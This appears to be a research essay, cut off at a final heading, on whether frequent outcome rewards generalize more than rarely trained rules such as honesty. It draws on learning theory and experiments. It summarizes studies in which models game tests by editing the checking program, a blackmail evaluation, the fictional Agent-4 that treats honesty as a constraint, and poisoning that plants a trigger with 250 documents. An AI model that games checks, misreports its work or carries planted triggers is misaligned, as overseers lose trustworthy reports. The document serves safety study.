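# Frequency, reward size and salience: what decides which training regularities become general dispositions

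## The frequency-gap argument and what would test it

AI companies train their systems to complete tasks and to follow certain rules while doing so, such as not lying to the user. Training covers a limited set of situations, and the systems are then used in many others. The frequency-gap argument is a recurring worry in AI safety that the drive to succeed will carry over to new situations but the rules will not, because training rewards success almost all the time and enforces any given rule only occasionally.

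The systems discussed here are neural networks, mostly large language models, whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each one would alter the error on a batch of examples, shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example answers, and gradient descent makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The update then makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behavior in low-scoring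 ones less likely. The training mixture is the whole collection of tasks and examples, with the proportions in which training draws on them.

A regularity is any pattern in the training mixture that a model could learn, such as that passing the tests earns reward or that lying reduces it. An outcome reward depends only on whether the model achieved the task's result. A constraint signal is a reward, penalty or demonstration that depends on how the model reached the result or whether it followed a rule. A general disposition is a learned tendency that appears in situations unlike those in training.

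### The premises and where they come from

With those terms, the argument runs:

1. Nearly every reinforcement-learning task rewards an outcome.
2. Few tasks carry a constraint signal.
3. The more often a regularity occurs in training, the stronger and more general the disposition it leaves behind.
4. Therefore outcome-seeking will become a general disposition, while constraints stay weak, or stay local to the kind of situation in which the model learned them.

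Anyone with access to a company's training mixture could check the claims about outcome rewards and constraint signals by counting how often each appears. But counting can't establish that frequency leads to generality, because that is a claim about how neural networks learn.

The argument is spread across several texts, some of them connected with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a fictional company trains a series of increasingly capable systems. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), a supplement on the goals such systems would have, gives the fullest account of the training. The fictional Agent-3 is trained on video games, mathematics and coding problems, computer-use tasks and logs of real AI research. Programs check some attempts and other AI models grade the rest. The forum version, *What goals will AIs have?*, opens with what is in effect the argument's first premise, "vast amounts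 of outcome-based reinforcement learning" on diverse tasks, short and long.

Kokotajlo also assumes that about 95% of research effort and experiment compute goes to improving Agent-3's capabilities on these tasks. That number doesn't measure the share of training examples that reward outcomes, because a company could devote 5% of its effort to building one good rule-checking grader and then run it on every attempt in the mixture. The claim that constraint signals are scarce rests instead on a vaguer remark. Kokotajlo says that the company's written rules, the "Spec", often have little bearing on computer use or AI research, and matter for "a small portion of the training tasks", which tend to look like chatbot conversations or to involve harmful requests. Kokotajlo gives no figure for that portion.

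*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, comes closest to defending the step from frequency to generality. They treat a model's behavior as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens these patterns when they lead to reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to learning from text. Training on a passage strengthens the model's memory of that passage, along with any general rules of thumb that would have helped to predict it. The general rules apply to many other passages too, so they are "updated more overall" than the narrow ones. The frequency-gap argument follows if outcome-seeking is like a general rule and a constraint is like a narrow one. But in their account, a constraint can survive as a motivation that operates only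 in certain contexts. And if a developer uses only a handful of reward functions, a set of separate motivations, one for each function, might earn full reward without any general drive.

*AI 2027* gives the clearest short statement of the whole argument in its passage on Agent-4, the successor to Agent-3. Agent-4's training was "mostly focused" on success at diverse, challenging tasks, with "a small portion" aimed at honesty. Agent-4 ends up liking success and treating everything else as "an annoying constraint", much as a profit-minded chief executive complies with regulations only as far as necessary. But the passage also gives a second reason for this outcome. Outside a narrow domain of checkable answers, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. A faulty honesty signal would teach the wrong lesson however often it appeared. So even a reader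 who finds the story believable cannot tell from it whether the rarity of honesty training caused the problem.

Several related arguments reach similar conclusions without relying on frequency. Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), attributes the danger to the algorithms. He argues that reinforcement learning searches for actions that maximize an objective by any available means, so ruthlessness is the default unless programmers find a way to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, argue that hard problems reward persistence, so training on generic puzzles produces driven behavior that nobody intended. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* refers to "sufficient quantities" of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which sounds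 closer to the frequency-gap argument, but his stated crux is whether the tasks run long enough to make resources and power worth acquiring. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the company Goodfire AI, comes closest to a frequency claim. It argues that almost any contact with reality gives a learner some feedback toward being smarter, whereas trainers must deliberately engineer every signal toward human values. That asymmetry concerns capability, though, and a model can be very capable without seeking results at the expense of rules. If outcome-seeking turned out to generalize, most of these accounts would fit the finding about as well as the frequency-gap argument does.

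### Rewards that depend on the means

The obvious reply is that a reward need not ignore how the model got its result. A grader can read the record of a coding attempt, give it a score *s* for working code, and subtract a penalty *λ* for each of the *v* rule violations it finds:

reward = *s* − *λv*

With such a formula on every task, constraint signals are as common as outcome rewards, so the argument's second premise no longer holds. The fictional systems already use something similar. In Kokotajlo's account, automated graders score Agent-3's actions and written reasoning against the Spec. In *AI 2027*, the copies that monitor Agent-4 judge both its task performance and its conduct, and their verdicts feed into training. The gap therefore depends on how a developer chooses to train.

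A defender of the argument has three answers. First, if no attempt at a given task breaks the rule, *v* is zero throughout and the penalty contributes nothing to the update, so a penalty can apply to every task and still affect training on very few of them. Second, graders detect some violations better than others. Kokotajlo suggests that helpfulness may be easier to train than honesty, because an overseer can tell whether the model accomplished the task but often cannot tell whether it was honest. Third, following some rules sacrifices more reward than following others. A model that never threatens its users is no less helpful for it, but one that stops to consider whether a job serves an unethical scheme, and sometimes refuses, will lose reward on tasks it was meant to complete. These answers apply to some rules much more than to others.

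### Count, share and breadth

"More often" is ambiguous too. It can refer to the count of a regularity (how many distinct examples show it), its share (what fraction of the training mixture they make up) or its breadth (how many distinct tasks it appears in). Suppose a developer trains a model on a million attempts, with a mixture that looks like this:

| Regularity | Count: distinct examples | Attempts at each | Share of all attempts | Breadth: distinct tasks |
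|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests earns reward | 5,000 | 160 | 80% | 2 |
| Misreporting one's work costs reward | 20,000 | 10 | 20% | 40 |

The reward for passing tests is four times as frequent as the honesty rule by share, but it is rarer by count because the developer reuses a small set of coding problems many times. Breadth also favors the honesty rule, but if all 20,000 honesty examples came from one type of customer-service chat, the rule would fall behind in breadth while still leading in count. Share can also change between training runs while count stays the same. If the developer added another million coding attempts, the number of honesty examples would not change, but their share would halve.

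If the rules' share of training matters, every new batch of coding tasks weakens them a little, even when the honesty data stays the same. If the number of examples matters instead, the rules need only enough examples, and further outcome training doesn't dilute them. Mallen and Shlegeris reason mostly about breadth, since the general patterns they describe gain from applying in many places.

The count also depends on how broadly one describes the regularity. "Passing the tests earns reward" occurs in two tasks in the table, while "scoring well earns reward" occurs in all of them, including the honesty tasks. But "doing what the developers asked for" may also describe nearly every rewarded attempt, and someone who regards honesty as part of what the developers asked for will see no gap. The choice of description can matter a great deal, as Kokotajlo's Agent-3 shows. Week-long tasks make up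 only a tiny portion of its training, yet it can do them because what it learned on many shorter tasks carries over. Whether more common lessons could strengthen a rarely trained rule in the same way depends on what the network treats as the same lesson.

### Learning, spreading and winning

The conclusion that outcome-seeking generalizes and constraints do not conflates three results that experiments can distinguish. A model has learned a regularity if it behaves accordingly in situations like those in training. The regularity has spread if the model also behaves that way in situations unlike those in training. It takes priority if the model still acts on it when another learned regularity would lead to different behavior.

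Models fairly often learn a behavior without generalizing it much. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training Claude models on prompts very similar to a blackmail test significantly reduced the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a separate, held-out alignment assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did generalize. Behavior learned from outcome rewards can also generalize poorly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that reward hacks, meaning that it earns the reward without doing the task the reward should measure. The paper says the model learned a toolkit of context-dependent strategies and a light drive to use them, "rather than a general disposition". The learned behavior spread only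 a little to tasks other than coding.

Jan Betley's *RL creates split personas* (2026) proposes a mechanism for such cases. An environment that rewards hacking pushes the model in a general direction ("hacking is OK") and in a conditional one ("hacking is OK in scenarios like this"). Training in other environments cancels much of the general push but leaves part of the conditional one. Betley offers this as a framing, without new experiments, and calls it far from proven. If it is right, a lesson can be frequent in one part of the training mixture without generalizing beyond it.

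Which disposition wins when two conflict is a separate question. Researchers at OpenAI used synthetic documents about situations in which a constraint blocks the task to put honesty in conflict with task completion. They found that the model's honesty in alignment evaluations depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. Either disposition could therefore win, depending on the model's beliefs about the situation.

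Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways a system might hold competing goals. In a weighted compromise, it always cares about both and trades one off against the other, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and the other goal the rest of the time. His example is a company that maximizes profit until a disaster strikes nearby, then devotes itself entirely to relief work. Frequency might plausibly set the weights in a weighted compromise. In an if-else compromise, a rare rule could win every conflict when its condition holds and have no effect otherwise. The frequency-gap argument treats "weak" and "local" as near equivalents, but such a rule would be local without being weak. Kokotajlo gave if-else compromises an 80% chance of featuring prominently in the true account of Agent-3's goals, and weighted ones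 40%. Two others who filled in the same table each gave both kinds the same probability, one 90% and the other 80%.

### What else could decide

Factors other than frequency could also decide which regularities become general dispositions. The size of an update may matter more than the number of updates, so that one severe penalty outweighs many routine successes. A network may also favor whichever regularity is easier to learn. Kokotajlo cites a small network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always toward the top right. When researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner, although "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" had fitted the training equally often. Pretraining may have linked a narrow lesson to a broad character that the model already knows from text, in which case a few examples could bring out the whole character. If the context already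 shows whether a rule will apply, the model can learn to follow the rule only in that context. Finally, training can choose between two goals only in distinguishing cases, where the goals recommend different behavior. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a nice model and a deceptively nice one, which earn identical rewards for as long as they act alike.

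These factors vary together in ordinary training. Outcome rewards are often more frequent than constraint signals and easier to check, and they may come from a wider range of tasks. To isolate frequency, an experimenter would have to hold the rule, the grader and the reward size constant, vary only the count, share or breadth of the constraint signal, and then test the model in unfamiliar situations, including some where following the rule means failing the task. If the frequency-gap argument is right, a rule that the model encountered as often and as widely as the reward for success should generalize about as broadly. It would count against the argument if such a rule failed to generalize, or if a rule that the model encountered only a few times generalized broadly.

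## How frequency and feature strength combine in a trained network

A theorist can change how often a pattern occurs, hold everything else fixed, and calculate what a network learns, which is hard to do in a training run. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use a theory of this kind in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* to study classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. They explain why classifiers often rely on shortcut features, which predict the right answer in training but fail elsewhere. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the land birds in front of land. A network can label most of these pictures correctly from the background alone, but it will then mislabel a duck in a field.

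### Large clusters speed up their own learning

Lim and colleagues treat the training data as a set of clusters, such as "waterbird on water" and "waterbird on land". Each example is the sum of a pattern shared by the whole cluster, called the cluster's mean, and random noise. *π* is the cluster's share of the training data. The length of the mean, *m*, measures how strong the pattern is. A large patch in the corner of a picture changes more pixels than a small one, so its *m* is larger.

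The effect of share on learning comes from the fact that all examples use the same parameters. When gradient descent takes a step to reduce the error on one example, the network's outputs on other examples move too. The neural tangent kernel is a table of these side effects, with an entry for each pair of examples that gives how far a small step on one moves the output on the other. Mathematicians can break such a table down into patterns, its eigenvectors, which training learns independently of one another. Each pattern has a number, its eigenvalue *λ*, that determines how fast its error shrinks:

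error after time *t* = initial error × e^(−*ηλt*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. In a linear network, whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, two examples affect each other more the more alike they are. A step on one picture with a watery background therefore improves the output on all similar pictures, and a big cluster helps itself along. If the cluster means are at right angles, so that no cluster's pattern contains any part of another's, the eigenvalue for a cluster is

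*λ* = *S* + *πm*²

where *S* is the average variance of the noise across the data. A larger share or a stronger pattern gives faster learning. (The kernel stays fixed during training only in an idealized, infinitely wide network, which Lim and colleagues assume for this result.)

When clusters overlap, the number of tasks that share a component also matters. Suppose ten kinds of task each have a share *π*, a private pattern of length 1, and a component of length 1 that all ten share. Applying Lim and colleagues' more general formula gives an eigenvalue of *S* + 11*π* for the pattern built mainly on the common component, and *S* + *π* for patterns that only distinguish the tasks. This is a small formal version of Mallen and Shlegeris's claim that training updates general rules more than narrow ones. But the mathematics does not determine whether the common component is scoring well or doing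 what the developers asked for.

### The weight a feature ends up with

Learning speed would matter little if every pattern eventually reached the same strength, so Lim and colleagues also calculate the weight *w* that a fully trained network gives to each feature. They assume a linear network, squared error as the measure of how wrong an answer is, and, for the simplest version, cluster means at right angles. The weight comes out of a trade-off, which is easiest to see in the part of the average error that depends on *w*:

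error = *π*(1 − *wm*)² + *Sw*²

On the feature's own cluster the network should output 1, and on average it outputs *wm*, so *π*(1 − *wm*)² is the cost of responding too weakly. But the examples in every cluster also vary at random along this feature's direction. A larger *w* lets more of that noise into the output, at a cost of *Sw*². The total is smallest when

*w* = *πm* / (*S* + *πm*²)

A rare feature gets a small weight because few examples benefit from it, while all of them pay for its noise. Multiplying by *m* gives the network's average output on the feature's own cluster:

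effect = *πm*² / (*S* + *πm*²)

Share and squared strength enter only as a product. For two clusters with *m* = 1 and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the formulas give these results, where a perfect output would be 1:

| Noise *S* | Output on the common cluster | Output on the rare cluster | Ratio of learning speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 16 |
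| 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

With *S* = 1 the rare feature has almost no effect. If the two clusters have opposite labels and equal noise, the network labels about 84% of the common cluster correctly and 54% of the rare one. That row is an extreme case, because clusters this noisy overlap heavily, whereas Lim and colleagues assume that the labels nearly separate them. With *S* = 0.01 the network labels practically every example in both clusters correctly. The last column shows the opposite trend for learning speed. When the noise is low, the rare pattern takes far longer to learn but almost catches up, whereas with high noise the two patterns develop at similar speeds and end up far apart. So the effect of frequency early in training can be much larger or smaller than its effect at the end.

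The same arithmetic applies when an input contains both patterns at full strength and one indicates the label 1 and the other −1. A linear network adds the two outputs. At *S* = 1 the sum is 0.44 in favor of the common pattern, and at *S* = 0.01 it is still 0.16, although the network has learned the rare pattern well. The patterns tie only when there is no noise. A network could therefore apply a rule correctly in every test where only that rule is relevant, yet follow a more frequent rule when the two conflict.

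Strength can compensate for rarity. Because *m* is squared, a feature with 1/19 the share of another has the same effect at its usual strength if it is √19, or about 4.4, times as strong. The weight *w* alone, however, rises with *m* only until *πm*² reaches *S*, and then falls, since a strong feature needs less weight to produce the right output. Lim and colleagues compare weights rather than effects, and they restrict their conclusions to clusters whose means have similar lengths.

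How much extra strength a feature needs to make up for a smaller share depends on the setup. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied a linear classifier trained on two groups of inputs that occupy the same region but follow different labeling rules, so it cannot fully satisfy both. In the long run, the classifier leans toward the rule of the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation (how widely the group's inputs spread). Strength is not squared here, so a group with a nineteenth of the other's share would need 19 times the other's spread to have equal influence.

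In Jain and colleagues' model, spread decides which group the network learns first, and share becomes important only late. They checked this with a small nonlinear network trained to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated. One group of digits made up a tenth of the data but had five times the contrast of the other. The network learned the rare, high-contrast group faster at first, but the common group later overtook it. The later result agrees with the formula, since 0.1 × 1 for the rare group is less than 0.9 × 0.2 for the common group.

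### What happened in nonlinear networks

Real networks are nonlinear, so Lim and colleagues tested how well their linear theory holds in a nonlinear network. They trained a small network to separate four clusters of points in a plane. Its single hidden layer used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so make the network nonlinear. The cluster means were all the same distance from the origin. When the noise was large, the boundary between the categories tilted as the clusters' shares of the data changed, and common clusters had more influence on it. When the noise was very small, the boundary depended only on the clusters' positions. Both results match the formula.

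The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues took ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network already trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It then recognized 93% of the waterbirds in front of water but only 47% of those in front of land. This gap clearly shows that the network used a shortcut, but not that the eigenvalues caused it. To test that link, they estimated how easily the network could learn a labeling, which they call its availability, by measuring how well the labeling lines up with the kernel eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. The shortcut labeling scored higher than the true one on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, but the average gaps were only 0.015 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's test predictions also matched the shortcut labels slightly better than the true ones (83% against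 82% on Waterbirds), but this was to be expected because Lim and colleagues had built the shortcut labels by inspecting those predictions.

Another of their experiments is more informative for the frequency-gap argument because it held the frequencies fixed and varied the earlier training. The task was to tell cats from dogs in a training set where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 that started from random parameters relied on color, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many pictures of cats and dogs, relied mainly on the animal. A language model has learned far more than that before fine-tuning, so a rule's share of the fine-tuning data may be a poor guide to how much it finally influences the model.

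### Why repetition teaches less and less

In all these models, an example changes the network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. With squared error, the size of the push from an example is proportional to its remaining error. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss instead, which penalizes a low probability for the right answer. If *g* is an example's score in favor of the correct label, then with two categories its push is proportional to

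1 / (1 + e^*g*)

The push is 0.5 at a score of 0, about 0.007 at a score of 5, and about 0.00005 at a score of 10. Ten thousand more repetitions of a pattern with a score of 10 therefore push the network about as hard as one completely ambiguous example, which has a score of 0.

A frequent pattern therefore uses up its advantage. Suppose one pattern has 19 times as many examples as another. At first it pushes 19 times as hard, so its scores rise faster, and as they rise each of its examples pushes less. For confident answers the push is close to e^(−*g*). The totals are equal when

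19 × e^(−*g*₁) = e^(−*g*₂)

that is, when the common pattern's score *g*₁ is ahead of the rare pattern's score *g*₂ by the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9. Frequency has then bought a head start of fixed size. If the frequent pattern is an outcome reward and the rare one a constraint, the gap in their influence can be much smaller than the gap in how often they occur.

### The maximum-margin limit

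If training continues, even the head start loses its importance. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the result behind this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Data are separable if the network can label every training example correctly. Once it does, larger weights make its correct answers more confident, which reduces cross-entropy but never brings it to zero, so the weights grow forever. Their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, does settle down, and only the direction affects which label the network chooses. They showed that a linear classifier's direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

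That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how many copies of them there are. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that counting an example five times as heavily is the same as putting five copies of it in the dataset, and adding copies does not move the points nearest the boundary. In the earlier calculation, a head start of 2.9 is a large part of a score of 10 but negligible in a score of 1,000.

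Byrd and Lipton (2018) brought this to wide attention with *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs and made errors on one animal count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, this weighting strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had mostly gone. The predictions of networks trained with different weightings matched about as often as those of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The effect faded even when Byrd and Lipton mislabeled 5% of the training images, because the networks could memorize the wrong labels. Removing examples of one animal did change the predictions, so giving an example more weight is not equivalent to adding more distinct examples.

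Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, on separable data, example weights can change how quickly a linear classifier converges but not the solution it converges to.

Frequency has a lasting effect when the network cannot fit all its training examples exactly. This explains the apparent conflict between the findings above and the formula of Lim and colleagues, in which share has a permanent effect. Their network is linear and their noisy clusters overlap, so it cannot fit every example exactly, and share determines which errors remain. When the noise is zero, the network can fit every example, and the effect of share disappears in their formula too.

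### Where frequency survives

Training also approaches the maximum-margin limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues found that the distance to it shrinks only logarithmically with the number of training steps. For the examples nearest the boundary, going from a score of 10 to a score of 20 takes roughly 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10 did. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that a linear classifier roughly aligns with the maximum-margin direction much sooner, but it guarantees only loose alignment, so frequency could still matter. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes through the training data before the effect of the more extreme weights settled in BERT, an early language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes. A company that stops after a few passes may never get near the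 point where frequency stops mattering.

Before that point, share can control the order of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. When the researchers gave errors on rare digits more weight, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, a pattern *R* times rarer takes about √*R* times as long to learn, and the extra weight doesn't change the endpoint.

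Anything that stops the scores from growing also preserves the effect of frequency. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the influence of example weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Lim and colleagues proved that as a penalty on large outputs gets stronger, the cross-entropy solution approaches the squared-error one, where frequency matters. Wang and colleagues attribute the fading influence of example weights to the push shrinking exponentially, and the weights keep their influence under losses whose push shrinks more slowly. Increasing a network's size probably weakens the effect of frequency. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighting affected larger models less than smaller ones, as expected if larger networks can fit more of their training data at once.

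Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that the number of distinct examples can matter even at the limit. The examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, and a larger sample contains more extreme ones. Suppose two bell-shaped classes have 10,000 and 100 examples. The most extreme example toward the other side lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the center of the large class and 2.5 from the center of the small one. The boundary runs halfway between these two examples, so it shifts about two-thirds of a standard deviation toward the small class, and the network mislabels more of that class. Copying each rare example a hundred times would not help. If the data have a hard edge instead of a tail, the shift practically disappears.

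Wang and colleagues derive a harsher version for data with very many dimensions. When one class is rare enough, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least an eighth of a balanced test set wrong. So the fading of example weights does not by itself help rare rules. It can also prevent a developer who has few examples of a rule from compensating by weighting them more heavily.

In language modeling, the same text can have several continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyzed a model that adjusts only its last layer and has enough freedom to match the data. The model learns the relative frequencies of the continuations that occur after a given text, and further training does not erase these frequencies. The maximum-margin rule determines only how the model separates these continuations from ones that never occur. How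 often the text itself appears in the data does not affect the final solution.

In this model, if a question comes up in only one training example in a thousand but always with an honest answer, its rarity slows learning without weakening the final habit. If the question is common but 5% of its answers are dishonest, the network ends up giving dishonest answers 5% of the time, however long it trains. Contradictory examples in the same situations could therefore do more lasting damage to a rarely trained rule than a large number of unrelated tasks.

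### From classifiers to dispositions

These results don't apply directly to the frequency-gap argument, because reinforcement learning differs from training a classifier. A classifier learns from correctly labeled examples, and the share of each kind of example is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so the shares change as its behavior changes. Once no attempt breaks a rule, the penalty for breaking it no longer affects the updates. A reward also gives less information than a label, because it scores an attempt without specifying the correct one.

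It is also unclear what value to use for *m*. The strength of a patch in a picture can be measured by counting the pixels it covers. For a regularity such as "lying is penalized", the strength would depend on how prominently the model's internal representation of a situation marks the possibility of lying, which comes largely from pretraining. Because Lim and colleagues' formula squares the strength, a modest error in estimating it could outweigh a large difference in share.

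The linear theory also leaves out if-else compromises between goals, the kind that would matter most. A linear classifier gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears, so it can represent Kokotajlo's weighted compromise but not an if-else one. A deep network can learn either, and the formula for *w* doesn't predict which one training will produce.

Finally, Lim and colleagues assume unlimited data, so their formula includes a pattern's share of the data but not its number of examples. The formula gives a rule with a 5% share the same weight whether the model saw 50 examples of it or 50,000.

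## How many examples a regularity needs: count, share and thresholds

Researchers can vary count and share directly in language models by adding examples of one kind and leaving the rest of the training data alone. Most of these experiments come from security research or work on unwanted behavior, so the added examples are usually examples of bad behavior. A developer who wants to teach a model a rule also needs to know how many examples it takes.

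### A nearly constant count

The best evidence for count comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models had far more data. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to teach one narrow behavior, producing gibberish after a particular phrase. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much ordinary text. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

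A hundred documents were not enough to teach the behavior, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same even though the share fell about twentyfold.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had trained on so far. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta) and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The formula Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results implies that a dataset 100 times as large needs only three or four more planted examples for the same success rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure is about five.

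Nothing else in the data competed with the planted behavior, because ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase. This is the easy case in Thrampoulidis's linear model, where rarity only slows learning. The result may not extend to constraints, because a rule such as honesty applies in situations that also come up in outcome training, where other behavior may earn more reward. If it did extend to them, the frequency-gap argument would be much weaker. The required count also isn't fixed, since the models needed more examples at lower learning rates.

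### Share, when other examples compete

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior that does have a competing alternative. Their models play a game where they combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one with its answer and one with the program that checks the answer. It can pass the check honestly or cheat by changing the numbers, the target or the checking program.

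For fine-tuning, the researchers collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the models still hardly ever cheated. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the check. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned first, it ended up cheating in 96% of its test attempts. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero.

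A 1.2% share of examples was enough to introduce cheating, but reinforcement learning made it common. A cheat that works earns full reward, which makes the next cheat more likely, until cheating becomes the usual behavior. When following a rule lowers reward, the same process makes attempts that follow it rarer, unless a grader checks for compliance.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. During reinforcement learning, cheating emerged most slowly with the 5% mixture. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with all three mixtures. In the two Qwen models, the final rates were about 19% and 40% with the 5% mixture, and between 45% and 52% with the other two mixtures.

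They conclude that share is the cause. They also suggest that their result differs from Souly and colleagues' because their own models are much smaller and need a higher concentration. The size explanation fails because Souly's models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters were even smaller, and 250 documents were enough for both. The experiment also doesn't separate share from count. The total is fixed at 2,000 and the three mixtures contain 100, 200 and 400 cheats, so both quadruple from the smallest mixture to the largest.

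In one of the study's two experiments, Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on 187 cheats among 15,599 solutions. In the other, it cheated about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 cheats among 2,000. The smaller number of cheats, at a higher share, led to more cheating, so count alone cannot explain the difference. But the larger dataset had about eight times as many honest solutions, which probably made the model better at the game, and models in this study tended to start cheating when their honest performance stalled or fell.

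The likelier reason for the disagreement with Souly is competition. Every honest solution in the mixture answers the same kind of request as a cheat, and in that situation relative frequency matters. The reinforcement learning stage makes eight attempts at each problem, and it can reinforce cheating only if at least one of them cheats. If a model starts out cheating as often as its fine-tuning examples do, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − share)⁸:

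| Share of cheats | Number of cheats | Chance that eight attempts include a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of 15,599 | about 187 | 9% |
| 5% of 2,000 | 100 | 34% |
| 10% of 2,000 | 200 | 57% |
| 20% of 2,000 | 400 | 83% |

This would explain why cheating starts later at a low share and why Llama-3.2-3B reached the same rate from all three mixtures. It doesn't explain the lasting gap in the Qwen models. The results for Qwen2.5-3B are hard to interpret because it cheated about 60% of the time when it went straight into reinforcement learning, which is more than after any of the three mixtures.

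Researchers who study damaged data also usually work with share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models on text with a random fraction corrupted and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. They prove that if training responded smoothly to the corruption, doubling a small corrupted share would roughly quadruple the damage. The measured damage also grew as a power of the share, but the power was not a whole number. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o lost a good deal of accuracy and safety when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was wrong. Share is a natural variable for overall quality, which depends on everything in the mixture. But Halder and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so count and share rose together in their runs too.

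### When dilution strengthens a pattern

Adding other data can even make a rare pattern stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that answer a request for a bird species with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. About 8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions then sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the rate rose to 72%, but only for requests containing a cue found in all the examples with obsolete names.

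The researchers also held the total at 5,000 examples and varied the archaic share. The 19th-century voice was most common at intermediate shares and appeared in less than 5% of answers when the examples were all archaic or all modern. The number of archaic examples mattered too. In a mixture of the same size, Google's Gemma-3-4b used the 19th-century voice in 77% of answers after 600 archaic examples and in 8% after 100.

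The effect depends on what the other examples are, so neither count nor share predicts these results. The modern bird names differed from the archaic ones only in the cue and the style, so the model could learn from the contrast. In related tests by Clarke and colleagues, unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat answers from a different source. As the share of insecure code grew, misaligned answers to prompts with a coding instruction became more common on average, although they became less common on some questions.

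If the same holds for constraints, a developer could strengthen a rarely trained rule by adding similar tasks where the rule doesn't apply. But the rule might then operate only where the model recognizes the right kind of situation.

### Thresholds and limited capacity

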